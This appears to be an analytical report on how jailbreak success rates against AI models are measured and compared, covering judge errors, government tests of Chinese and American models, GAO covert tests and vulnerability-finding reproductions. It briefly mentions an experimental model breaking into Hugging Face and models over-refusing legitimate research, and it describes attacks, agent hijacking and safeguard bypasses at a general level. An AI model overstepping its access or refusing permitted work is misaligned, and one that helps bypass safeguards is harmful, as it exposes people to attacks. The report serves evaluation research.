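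Some researchers instead count a request as a success only if the attack works on all k attempts (*The Great Pretender*, 2026), so the rate falls as k rises. A rate reported "with ten attempts" could therefore mean that at least one attempt worked or that all ten did. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that testers choose the numbers of attempts before they start and report the rate at each, so that nobody can pick the most flattering number afterwards.

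### Harmless requests and counted refusals

A rate also means little if the test requests are not harmful. The 160 requests in the jailbreak study were supposed to break AI companies' usage policies, yet the models answered between 31% and 52% of them without any jailbreak, and over 80% in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They also reviewed ten requests about political activities and judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, clearly would not in two, and was borderline in the other seven.

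Test requests that are not clearly harmful can distort a comparison even if every system gets the same requests. Suppose only one of ten requests is clearly harmful. A system that refused that request and answered the other nine would have an attack success rate of 90%, while a system that refused all ten would have a rate of zero, even though both refused the only clearly harmful request. A higher rate for one type of harm than another also does not show that a system is weaker there, because the requests in that category may be milder.

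Some testers use refusal counts as a measure of safety. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues tested this approach in *RefusalBench* (2026), using 141 protein-design prompts that were similar in wording but involved proteins of differing danger. The 19 models tested refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of these prompts. The model that best distinguished risky prompts from benign ones ranked seventh by overall refusal rate, behind models that refused more legitimate research.

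A system can answer a harmful request without refusing and still give nothing harmful, so subtracting its refusal rate from 100% does not give its attack success rate. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compared GPT-6-Luna on its own with DrugAgent, a research agent built on it. The model alone refused 46.0% of harmful requests and gave a harmful answer to 2.7%. DrugAgent refused only 8.7%, but it also gave fewer harmful answers, at 1.3%.

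An attack can stop a model from refusing without getting it to help. Nguyen and colleagues measured a 96.0% success rate for one family of attacks with a judge that only looked for refusal phrases, and a 2.7% success rate with a judge that assessed whether the answer was specific and convincing. They read 50 answers from one of the models and found that 31 merely restated the request.

### Errors by the judge

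A judge makes two kinds of mistake: it can miss harmful answers, and it can flag harmless ones. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers it correctly flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags. If a is the true attack success rate and each request gets one answer, then

expected rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true attack success rate of 0.5, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. On the first system's answers, the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16, so the expected measured rate is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46. On the second system's answers, it has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, which gives 0.60. The second system looks clearly worse only because the judge misses fewer of its successful attacks and wrongly counts more of its failed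 ones as successes.

Using the same judge for both systems does not make a comparison fair, and neither does showing that the judge is equally accurate on both. One system's style may confuse the judge more. Chouldechova and colleagues mention a study whose judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models. In the same study, Claude 3 Haiku scored lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a judge that followed fixed rules (24% against 40%), but higher with a language model as the judge (64% against 36%).

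Judge error can shift a measured attack success rate by no more than the judge's overall error rate, because the shift equals the share of answers wrongly flagged minus the share wrongly passed. A judge that is 80% accurate on each of two systems can therefore create a false gap of at most 40 points between them. Its errors alone could produce a gap of 10 or 20 points, but only a much less accurate judge could produce one as wide as CAISI reported between DeepSeek's model and American ones, 94% against 8%.

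It is hard to say how accurate judges usually are. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six common judges on the same human-labelled answers, and the best agreed with people 92% of the time on one dataset and 95% on another. When few answers are harmful, a judge can have high overall accuracy even if many of the answers it flags are harmless. On the second dataset, one judge was 85.5% accurate, but over a third of the answers it flagged were harmless according to the human labels.

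*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion from 6,642 human-labelled answers. On a set balanced between harmful and harmless answers, judges did little better than chance, and one judge's accuracy on plain requests ranged from 45% for one model to 58% for another. But the researchers labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the easy refusals, so the near-chance result describes difficult cases rather than a typical test. It is still worrying that people considered only 22% of those flagged answers harmful.

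A judge's accuracy in one study may not hold in another. *JailMeter* (2026) reported that a judge called StrongREJECT caught only 26% of the successful jailbreaks in one dataset, while Mu's figures for the same dataset imply that it caught nearly 90%. StrongREJECT is largely a set of scoring instructions for a language model, and the two studies probably gave those instructions to different models.

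False positives inflate an attack's measured success rate much more when the attack makes many attempts at each request. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its harmless ones. If the errors are independent, an attack that makes 392 attempts per request will appear to succeed on 98% of requests. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest measured success rate relied on very large numbers of attempts, and its rate became the lowest once the researchers corrected for false positives.

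If testers know the judge's error rates, they can work backwards to the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction that comes from rearranging the formula above:

a = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the first system in the example, the correction gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5, and for the second (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5, so the false gap disappears. The correction works only if it uses each system's own error rates. If testers use the average of the two for both systems, a TPR of 0.83 and an FPR of 0.23, the corrected rates are 0.38 and 0.62, and the false gap grows from 14 points to 23.

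Fiedler found the same problem with real data in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), where the judges marked answers to biology questions. One model was actually 4.8 points more accurate than another, but two judges put it about 12 points behind. Correcting the scores with error rates shared across both models widened that gap to 22 points for one judge and 33 for the other. No correction can make the comparison fully reliable when a judge is this poor. Using separate error rates for each model avoided a confidently wrong ranking, but the corrected results were either too uncertain to be useful or exaggerated the better model's lead.

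### Conditions for accepting a comparison

A regulator or court should first decide what it wants to know, because that determines the appropriate threat model. To learn what ordinary users are likely to encounter, it should use a test of the public product on its normal settings, with few attempts. To learn what a determined attacker could get, it should use a test that allows many attempts and skilled prompting. A success rate from one of these tests is weak evidence about the other question.

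Whoever offers the comparison should be able to state which versions they tested, when, through which service and with what settings. The service matters because it may add its own safeguards. Weidener and colleagues found that nearly all refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code, and attributed these refusals to the company's service rather than to the models. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request, can also alter the attack success rate considerably.

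The full record of requests, answers and verdicts is the most useful thing to ask for. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published studies often define their rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their code, problems that are often impossible to fix later without detailed logs. With the full record, an opposing expert can exclude the harmless requests, recalculate the rates with equal numbers of attempts, and ask people to label a random sample of each system's answers. The sample should include answers that the judge passed as harmless, to show what it missed. A court would probably need to restrict who sees the record, since it would contain hazardous outputs.

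Even then, small differences between attack success rates may stay unresolved. With a hundred human-labelled harmless answers from each system, a false positive rate of 20% could be estimated only to within about 8 percentage points either way. Fiedler advises weakening the claim in such cases rather than looking for the correction that gives the most favourable result. A regulator could reasonably treat a small gap as no evidence of a difference when the judge's error is unknown.

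However, the two tests need not follow an identical procedure. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a test of toxic speech in Canada needs different materials in English and French, although the definition of toxic speech should be the same. Identical procedures can also give misleading results. If a developer has trained its newer model on the published test requests, that model may do well on them without being safer in general.

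A sound comparison may also fail to show why one product is worse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI researchers tested a new method of safety training by building two models that were meant to differ only in that method. They also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, but acknowledged that these differed in design, training data and general ability too. Someone who wants to blame a product's higher attack success rate on one decision, such as not filtering training data, needs evidence more like the first comparison.

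### What one confirmed output can prove

None of these conditions applies to someone who only wants to prove that a system can produce a certain output. Chouldechova and colleagues call this kind of testing an "existence proof" and exempt it from their criticisms. One harmful answer from a known version of a system refutes a claim that its safeguards always block that request. Amazon's report on Fable 5 and Anthropic's reply that other models could do the same were both evidence of this kind. Neither included a rate, so they could not show whether Fable 5's safeguards failed more often than those of its rivals.

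Someone with relevant expertise should check that an output would really help a person cause harm, since Nguyen and colleagues found that some answers their judges counted as successes were incoherent. Failing to get an output proves much less than getting one. If a rival model gives a particular harmful answer 1% of the time, there is a 37% chance that a hundred independent attempts will all fail, and a tester may wrongly conclude that only the other model is dangerous.

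How much the missing attack success rate matters depends on the harm. If a model produces a complete, working plan for a serious attack, the recipient can copy and share it, so it makes little difference whether the model complies 1% or 5% of the time. With sexual images of real people, each output can do new harm, so a system that produces them five times as often may well cause about five times the harm.

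## Side-by-side tests of released models

Neither Anthropic nor the government published an attack success rate for Fable 5 during the June dispute. The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence in Turin has since published one in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026). The paper reports that Fable 5 gave harmful answers on 2.72% of attempts, compared with 5.76% for the older Opus 4.8 and 8.19% for the newer Fable 5.1.

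### Three Claude models under the same attacks

Franco used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, which ranged from cybersecurity and child safety to copyright and medical advice. An uncensored open-weight model acted as the attacker and wrote the prompts without help from a human expert. Two kinds of attack ran in full against all three models: an adaptive search, in which the attacker revised its prompts after seeing the replies, and a single persuasive rewording. Each model faced 15,652 attempts, one per request for each kind of attack. A search counted as one attempt however many prompts it used.

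During the attacks, a scoring model flagged answers that looked harmful. Five judge models from five companies, none of them Anthropic, then reviewed the flagged answers, and Franco counted an attempt as successful only if at least four judges labeled the answer harmful. The panel rejected 40% of the answers flagged in the search against Fable 5. Harmful answers that the scorer missed never reached the panel, so the true rates may be higher.

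Nobody has checked the panel's verdicts against human judgement on a large scale. In a small sample that Franco read, about a fifth of the confirmed answers opened with a refusal or a caution and then mostly supplied the requested material. A judge that checked only for refusal phrases would have marked them as safe.

With this many attempts, chance error is less than half a percentage point either way. Choosing which attempts to count changes the result much more.

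| Harmful answers as a share of | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All matched attempts | 2.72% | 5.76% | 8.19% |
| Cybersecurity attempts | 0.28% | 9.24% | 1.17% |
| Child-safety attempts | 5.15% | 10.78% | 5.02% |
| All attempts, if one judge's vote is enough | 4.45% | 10.39% | 9.91% |
| All attempts, if all five judges must agree | 0.82% | 1.37% | 4.11% |
| Answered attempts only, adaptive search | 9.7% | 10.1% | 12.1% |
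| Answered attempts only, persuasion | 0.7% | 3.1% | 9.5% |

Fable 5.1 has the highest overall rate, but Opus 4.8 did far worse on cybersecurity, giving 134 harmful answers compared with 17 from Fable 5.1 and 4 from Fable 5. Cybersecurity made up only about 9% of the requests. If it had made up more than about 30%, with the other categories in their original proportions, Opus 4.8 would have had the highest overall rate. The overall ranking is therefore of little use to an official worried about cyberattacks, as the White House was in June. Results vary even more across narrower categories. Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers on 45.6% of attempts about psychological manipulation, while Fable 5, which had the lowest overall rate, was the worst of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%.

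The order also depends on how many of the five judges must call an answer harmful. Opus 4.8 has the highest rate if one or two votes are enough, and Fable 5.1 if three or more are required. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash called only 20% of the reviewed answers harmful, while the other four judges called between 58% and 67% harmful, so a rule that all five must agree depends heavily on Gemini. Fable 5 has the lowest overall rate at every threshold, so its position is more secure than the order of the other two, which Franco advises people to quote only together with the voting rule.

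Fable 5's lead comes partly from its empty replies, which Franco counted as failed attacks. It gave a non-empty reply on 56.1% of attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1. Without the empty replies, the three models are fairly close under adaptive search but still far apart under persuasion. Franco concludes that the models differ mainly in their resistance to persuasion, and that Fable 5's advantage under search comes largely from declining to engage.

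That conclusion may go slightly too far. The models answered different sets of attempts, and if Fable 5 tended to block the most dangerous ones, those it answered would not be comparable with those Opus 4.8 answered. Both ways of counting are valid. The rate over all attempts suits a question about the deployed system, because a member of the public who gets an empty reply has received nothing harmful. The rate over answered attempts is more relevant to an attacker who has found a way to stop the blocking.

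### Blocked requests and changes between rounds

A refusal written by a model contains text, so many of the empty replies may have come from a safeguard classifier that cut the exchange off. Franco does not report classifier blocks separately, and lists as a limitation that the study did not model production safeguards such as output filters and monitoring. However, the study reached the models through a hosted service, and Weidener and colleagues attributed nearly all the refusals in their tests of Anthropic's models to the company's service. Some of Anthropic's production safeguards were therefore probably active in the Italian tests too.

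Franco also does not say what happened to the blocked requests that Anthropic's system would normally pass to Opus 4.8. If the system passed them on during the tests, some answers recorded under Fable 5 would have come from Opus 4.8. The results suggest that this happened rarely, if at all. When asked to develop exploits, Opus 4.8 gave harmful answers on 21.9% of attempts and both Fable models gave none, which would be surprising if Opus 4.8 had been answering for them.

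Fable 5's rate of 0.28% could understate how often users of the public product can get a harmful answer. A blocked request gets an empty reply in the tests, but in the product Opus 4.8 may answer it, and Opus 4.8 had a rate of 9.24% on cybersecurity. Franco also gives no date for the tests of Fable 5, so it is unclear whether they came before or after Anthropic added its new classifier in June.

Another weakness of the comparison between the two Fable models is that Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the others, with a newer attacker model. If the new attacker was better, Fable 5.1 would look less safe than it is. Franco points out that a better attacker should not make a model look safer, yet the rate for child-safety requests under adaptive search fell from 10.2% for Fable 5 to 5.5% for Fable 5.1.

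Franco also argues that a better attacker should help both kinds of attack about equally, whereas the gap between the Fable models was very large under persuasion and "exactly zero" under search once unanswered attempts were excluded. But the study's results table shows a gap under search, 9.7% versus 12.1%, and the new attacker may explain some or all of it. A similar-sized attacker is a much less plausible explanation for the rise from 0.7% to 9.5% under persuasion. Running the new attacker against Fable 5 would settle this, but Franco has not done so.

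A second change may have made Fable 5.1 look safer. In the search against that model, the attacker also did the initial flagging. The panel confirmed 94% of its flags, compared with 60% of the flags for Fable 5. The higher rate may mean that the attacker flagged only the obvious cases and missed others.

The remaining campaigns don't fill these gaps because none was completed on all three models. A third kind of attack, which refined one prompt repeatedly, covered 38 of the 55 subcategories for Opus 4.8 and 27 for Fable 5, but Franco abandoned it on Fable 5.1 because of the cost. A fourth, which disguised requests in fixed ways, succeeded on no more than 0.2% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and Franco did not try it on Fable 5.1. The study's totals of 1,315 harmful answers from Opus 4.8, 620 from Fable 5 and 1,282 from Fable 5.1 can't be compared because they come from different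 numbers of attacks.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

The Italian study compared three products from one company, while CAISI has compared models from rival countries. American politicians have used CAISI's results to argue for restricting the Chinese models.

CAISI's September 2025 report covered three DeepSeek models and four American ones: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4. Besides the rates of 94% and 8% under a common jailbreak, CAISI reported on hijacking, in which an attacker gets an AI agent to abandon its user's task and follow malicious instructions. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole users' login details.

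Hosted safeguards were probably not present for both the DeepSeek and American models. CAISI ran the models' weights locally instead of using the developers' services, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. This is very unlikely to be true of GPT-5 and Opus 4, whose weights are not public, but if it is true of DeepSeek's models, any filters on DeepSeek's own app played no part. The most natural comparison would have been with gpt-oss, which people can also download and run themselves, but CAISI's announcement gives only a combined figure for the American models.

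Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, said the report showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Representative Darin LaHood hoped the report would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). The hijacking result supports such a ban better than the jailbreak result does. Hijacking can harm an official who uses the model as an agent, whereas a jailbreak needs a user who wants the harmful answer, and banning DeepSeek from government devices would not stop a criminal from downloading it.

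CAISI did not measure jailbreaks in every evaluation. Its December 2025 results for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking covered capability and censorship, and its May 2026 results for DeepSeek V4 Pro covered capability and cost. The DeepSeek results show how much the choice of tests can matter. V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but CAISI put it about eight months behind on its own benchmarks, which it had committed to in advance.

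CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tests safeguards again and describes its set-up much more fully. CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, including their classifiers. It downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers without adding any safeguards, as someone hosting them privately would. CAISI warned that tests of Z.ai's own service might give different results. The comparison therefore shows fairly well what a misuser could get from a self-hosted GLM-5.2 and from a public American product, but not whether Z.ai trains its models less carefully than American companies do.

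CAISI sent each model 30 cyber requests with a clearly stated malicious purpose, first plainly and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. GLM-5.2 fully complied with a low percentage of the requests in both cases, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. Thirty requests give only a rough estimate, since a model that complied with three of them could have a true compliance rate anywhere from about 2% to 27%.

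The same model refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to build working exploits without openly malicious framing. It complied with sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI scored only whether those answers were compliant and detailed, not whether they were correct. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks worked on the model, and it withstood automated attacks for longer than other open-weight models but not for as long as closed American ones.

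This mixed record fits poorly with the claim in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that Chinese models' safeguards are "consistently weak". Refusing more is also not always safer. Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that, after an experimental OpenAI model broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, the company investigated with a Chinese open-weight model because commercial American ones had refused to analyse some of the malicious code.

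CAISI used the opposite set-up to measure capability, with the American models' system-level safeguards switched off. On a benchmark that tests exploit development, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, Opus 4.8 38.1% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57.2%.

UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 six days after the GLM-5.2 assessment. They found that K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. The American models again ran without their system-level safeguards, so the tests could not show whether those safeguards would have worked better. K3 scored 32% on the exploit benchmark, but it never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, in any of the 41 tasks, while the best models achieved it in 20 on average. The joint assessment gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24%, slightly higher than in the earlier assessment,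 which is a reason to give little weight to differences of two or three points.

CAISI's newest assessment, published on September 17, 2026, covers GLM-5.3. According to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, CAISI calls it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. They also reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with safeguards on.

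Anthropic competes with Z.ai and was testing its own product, so an outside replication would be valuable. The result is plausible for the Fable models, which had very low cybersecurity rates in the Italian study. It is harder to reconcile with the 9.24% for Opus 4.8, unless Anthropic used simpler attacks or tested different Claude models. Anthropic also tested Claude with its safeguards in place, so the comparison does not show how the two models would fare if a user could remove the safeguards from both.

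In November, a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China drew on both findings. It cited CAISI's parent agency on GLM-5.3's cyber abilities and "an American frontier AI developer" on the model's resemblance to Mythos Preview. The chairmen argued that Chinese models were spreading through American companies as Huawei's network equipment once had, and that the US government should act sooner this time. They added that anyone can strip the safeguards from the public weights with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

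Removing Chinese models from American companies could protect those companies from hijacking or dependence on a foreign supplier. It would do much less to stop attackers, who can keep using copies they have downloaded. An American developer could even use the finding to argue that restricting a model like Mythos Preview now achieves less, because people can get something similar from Z.ai. Just Security proposes that the government first publish test results, then develop standards from them, and then possibly bar American firms from hosting models that fail, since a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allies.

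### The GAO's covert tests

In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, then the four most-used AI platforms. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (October 16, 2026) reports that all four produced information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack. Two did so for a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and two for an attack on the electrical grid.

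Every platform's safeguards reacted at some point by refusing, removing information or suspending the account. GAO got past them each time with common techniques. Each plan took less than 12 hours. GAO used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check whether the information was viable. This is a more demanding check than a panel of judge models can provide, because it tests whether a plan could work, not just whether it looks harmful.

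GAO's tests found that safeguards can fail but did not measure how often attacks succeed. GAO randomly assigned each platform a single scenario, so the results can't show whether a platform given the bombing scenario would have resisted the grid scenario better. GAO also identified the platforms only by letter in its results. A developer could cite the report as evidence that its rivals' safeguards fail too, but not that they fail as often or as easily as its own.

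The tests had no control group using a search engine, so they do not measure how much the platforms added to what was already available. They were also about six months old when Gliha and Freeman (2026) covered them on November 18 in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. If GAO finished testing in the spring, it used a version of Claude that predated Fable 5.

### From one release to the next

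Fable 5 was at least as safe as the Claude release before it, but Fable 5.1 was probably less safe than Fable 5 under persuasion. Its rate over all attempts was about 18 times Fable 5's, although the exact multiple is doubtful because the test used a new attacker. Fable 5.1 did better than Fable 5 on child-safety requests under adaptive search. Franco therefore recommends a separate test for each version and each category of harm.

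Weaknesses sometimes survive an update. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that a public jailbreak for DeepSeek's previous model worked unchanged on V4 Pro. Low-skill attackers got past V4 Pro's safeguards in 98% to 100% of cases in every area tested, including cyberattacks and terrorism. An old failure is a good reason to try the same attack on the new model, which takes little effort. If the attack fails, the developer has fixed that problem but may have introduced others, as the persuasion results for Fable 5.1 suggest.

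Capability can change as quickly as safeguards. In July, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar in cyber ability to Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Anyone still relying on the July result in October would have badly underestimated the capability available for download.

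A version number does not fully identify a hosted system, because the company can change the safeguards without changing the name. Anthropic did so when it brought Fable 5 back with a new classifier, so tests of "Fable 5" from June 10 and July 10 could give different results. A downloaded copy of an open model's weights stays the same, so a test of that copy remains valid for as long as people use it unmodified.

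Testers can keep up with releases if their governments let them publish. UK AISI and CAISI released their assessment of Kimi K3 one week after the model came out, and CAISI (2026) released its assessment of GLM-5.2 after a month. CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, according to a former State Department official writing in Just Security, but the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. By the time CAISI published its comparison in September, DeepSeek had released two newer models, which CAISI also had to test.

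## Testing whether other models can do the same with equal effort

Whether another model "can do the same" depends partly on how much effort testers put into elicitation, the work of getting a model to show what it can do. They can give the model tools, allow it hundreds of attempts, pay for days of computing, have an expert guide it, or train it further. Testers who already know the answer may also give part of it away in the question.

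The amount of effort testers allow can by itself change a model's test results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) normally gives models up to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, for each of its self-contained cyber tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks within this limit, and always solved the sixth once the testers lifted it.

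"Equal effort" can mean the same number of attempts, the same spending, or the best that skilled testers can get from each model. These definitions can favour different models. AISI found that recent models gain disproportionately from larger budgets, so a low limit tends to hide part of their lead over older ones. Equal spending is probably the most relevant definition for predicting what misusers would do if one model became unavailable, because someone with a cheaper model can try more often.

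If a comparison model succeeds with less help than the original model had, the developer's argument gets stronger. If it needs more help, the test shows only that it can do the task with that help. Anthropic didn't report how much help each model had in its June reproduction test, so outsiders can't tell which case applies.

### Finding a flaw and recognising one

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, and limited access to it because it was skilled at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. Several security companies, including AISLE, Semgrep and Vidoc Security, then tried to reproduce its published findings with models that anyone could use. All three sell tools for finding flaws, so none of them was neutral.

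AISLE's chief scientist, Fort, published the best-known attempt, *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, within days. He tested eight small or cheap models on two flaws that Anthropic had showcased, a fairly straightforward one in the operating system FreeBSD and a subtler one that had remained in OpenBSD for 27 years. He gave the models the faulty passage of code and asked whether it was secure. All eight found the FreeBSD flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fully worked out the OpenBSD flaw.

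The models had a lot of help. For FreeBSD, Fort told them which value came from the network. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a writer with a background in penetration testing, points out that the OpenBSD prompt named the comparisons to examine and the condition under which they might go wrong. The faulty FreeBSD passage is about 58 lines long, and the system's kernel has about 7.5 million, so anyone who hands a model that passage has already ruled out almost all of the code.

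Fort acknowledged that his results were an upper bound on what the models would achieve in an unaided search. He argued that a good scaffold, the software that feeds a model files and prompts, would narrow the search in the same way. That is a fair defence, but it means other people would need such a scaffold as well as the model.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested the objection by giving five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, either the whole file or just the faulty passage, and ran each test eight times. The prompt asked the models to find "the vulnerability", which still revealed that there was one. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* also started from the right file, but had the model divide it into passages and a separate agent examine each one.

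| Test | What the models saw | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISLE, first test | Faulty passage, with hints | Found by 8 of 8 models | Fully worked out by 1 of 8 models |
| Semgrep | Faulty passage | Right kind of flaw in all 24 runs of the three flagship models | At least part of the flaw in nearly every run of four of the five models |
| Semgrep | Whole file | Right passage as main finding in 2 of 40 runs | Right passage as main finding in 1 of 40 runs |
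| Vidoc Security | Whole file, which the model divided up | Found in 6 of 6 runs | Found in 3 of 6 runs |
| AISLE, later scanner | Whole file, in several automated stages | Found in 13 of 18 runs | No result claimed |

Pointing a model to the faulty code makes the task much easier, but *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* says that the models Semgrep tested "still mostly failed" even when they saw only the faulty function. Semgrep's tables support this only under its strictest standard, which required models to identify every component of the flaw.

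The table also shows that a single model's results can depend heavily on the set-up. On OpenBSD, Opus 4.6 named the wrong passage in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs but found the flaw in all three of Vidoc Security's runs. The two companies graded answers differently, but a good part of the gap probably came from Vidoc's separate agents, which ensured that every passage was examined closely. Someone who had seen only Semgrep's whole-file result would have badly underestimated the model.

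Even with the better set-up, GPT-5.4 missed the OpenBSD flaw all three times. Both models also had only partial success with two other Mythos findings, in the video software FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL. Vidoc Security did not try to build Anthropic's FreeBSD exploit.

None of these tests matched Anthropic's own effort. The company ran its search about a thousand times to find the OpenBSD flaw, for under $20,000 in total, and found several dozen other problems along the way. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. A fair test would give another model the same budget and all of OpenBSD's code, then count everything it found.

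### False alarms

A program that called all code vulnerable would also have found the FreeBSD flaw every time. The models Fort tested also correctly explained the cause, but a reader on X noticed that one of them still reported a flaw after FreeBSD had repaired the code. Fort then ran six models three times each on the repaired passage, and they wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs. Only gpt-oss-120b was right every time about both the flawed and repaired versions.

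Fort's follow-up, *System Over Model*, was a more serious test. He built a simple scanner that sends every file to a cheap model and then has the model review its own findings. On the repaired FreeBSD file, the scanner wrongly reported the old flaw in only one of 18 runs. That figure doesn't count false reports of other flaws, so the scanner could have made any number of them and still scored well.

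Fort also ran the scanner on about 35,000 FreeBSD files, which produced hundreds of reports even after the automated review. Across that many files, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce 350 reports. Fort examined the 30 to 40 highest-ranked reports and found several real flaws that nobody had reported before, at least one of which a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed. All his scans and tests cost under $100 in total. Because nobody knew beforehand where the flaws were, this is better evidence that cheap models can discover flaws than the first study provided. It does not show that they would find as many flaws as Mythos Preview, or flaws as serious.

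An independent researcher got noisier results from the same scanner. clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* describes running it on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models small enough for one consumer graphics card. One model's run ended with 30 reports. The researcher read them all and found one real flaw, which was not the one Mythos Preview had found. The model missed Mythos Preview's flaw through bad luck, since it caught that flaw in all 17 repeat scans of the file. An extra automated check cut the 30 reports to five, but the researcher designed it already knowing which flaw it had to keep.

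How much these false positives protect anyone depends on the attacker. A skilled one needs only one real flaw and can check 30 reports fairly quickly, while a novice may have no idea which to believe. It is also hard to say how many fewer false positives Mythos Preview produces. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security), Bruce Schneier complained that the public did not know how often the model wrongly flagged code. He reportedly advises AISLE, but the complaint is reasonable.

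Results from real projects are mixed. In May, the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had Mythos scan the code, and it found one confirmed vulnerability, of low severity. AISLE's system then found six more, as Fort pointed out in a reply to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*. But AISLE used its full commercial system, which had been scanning curl since 2025, so the result is weak evidence about small models on their own. The essay itself notes that Firefox's developers credited Mythos with finding 271 of the 423 security bugs they fixed in April.

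Unequal conditions can also make the stronger model look worse. In Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, Mythos came 15th out of 17 at finding a type of flaw that lets one user open another's records. It found fewer of these flaws than an open-weight model that cost $4.29 a run. But Mythos ran inside a product set up to look for many types of flaw, and Semgrep scored its answers by a different method.

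### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

The security companies mostly changed prompts and scaffolds, but people who download an open-weight model can also train it further. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI did this with gpt-oss before releasing the models in August 2025, training gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at hazardous tasks in biology and cybersecurity. The adapted gpt-oss still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI said these findings contributed to its decision to release the models.

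OpenAI's gpt-oss is the clearest case of a developer using other open models to justify a release. The researchers adapted gpt-oss through training but did not do the same for the open-weight models they compared it with. Those models would probably have scored higher with similar training, so the test is more likely to have overstated what gpt-oss added than to have understated it, which makes OpenAI's conclusion more cautious.

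The comparison with o3 supports release only if o3's rating was right and OpenAI's training came close to the worst that outsiders could do. OpenAI had more expertise than most attackers, but it wanted to release the model, and people who download the weights can keep working on them for years.

### Succeeding once and succeeding reliably

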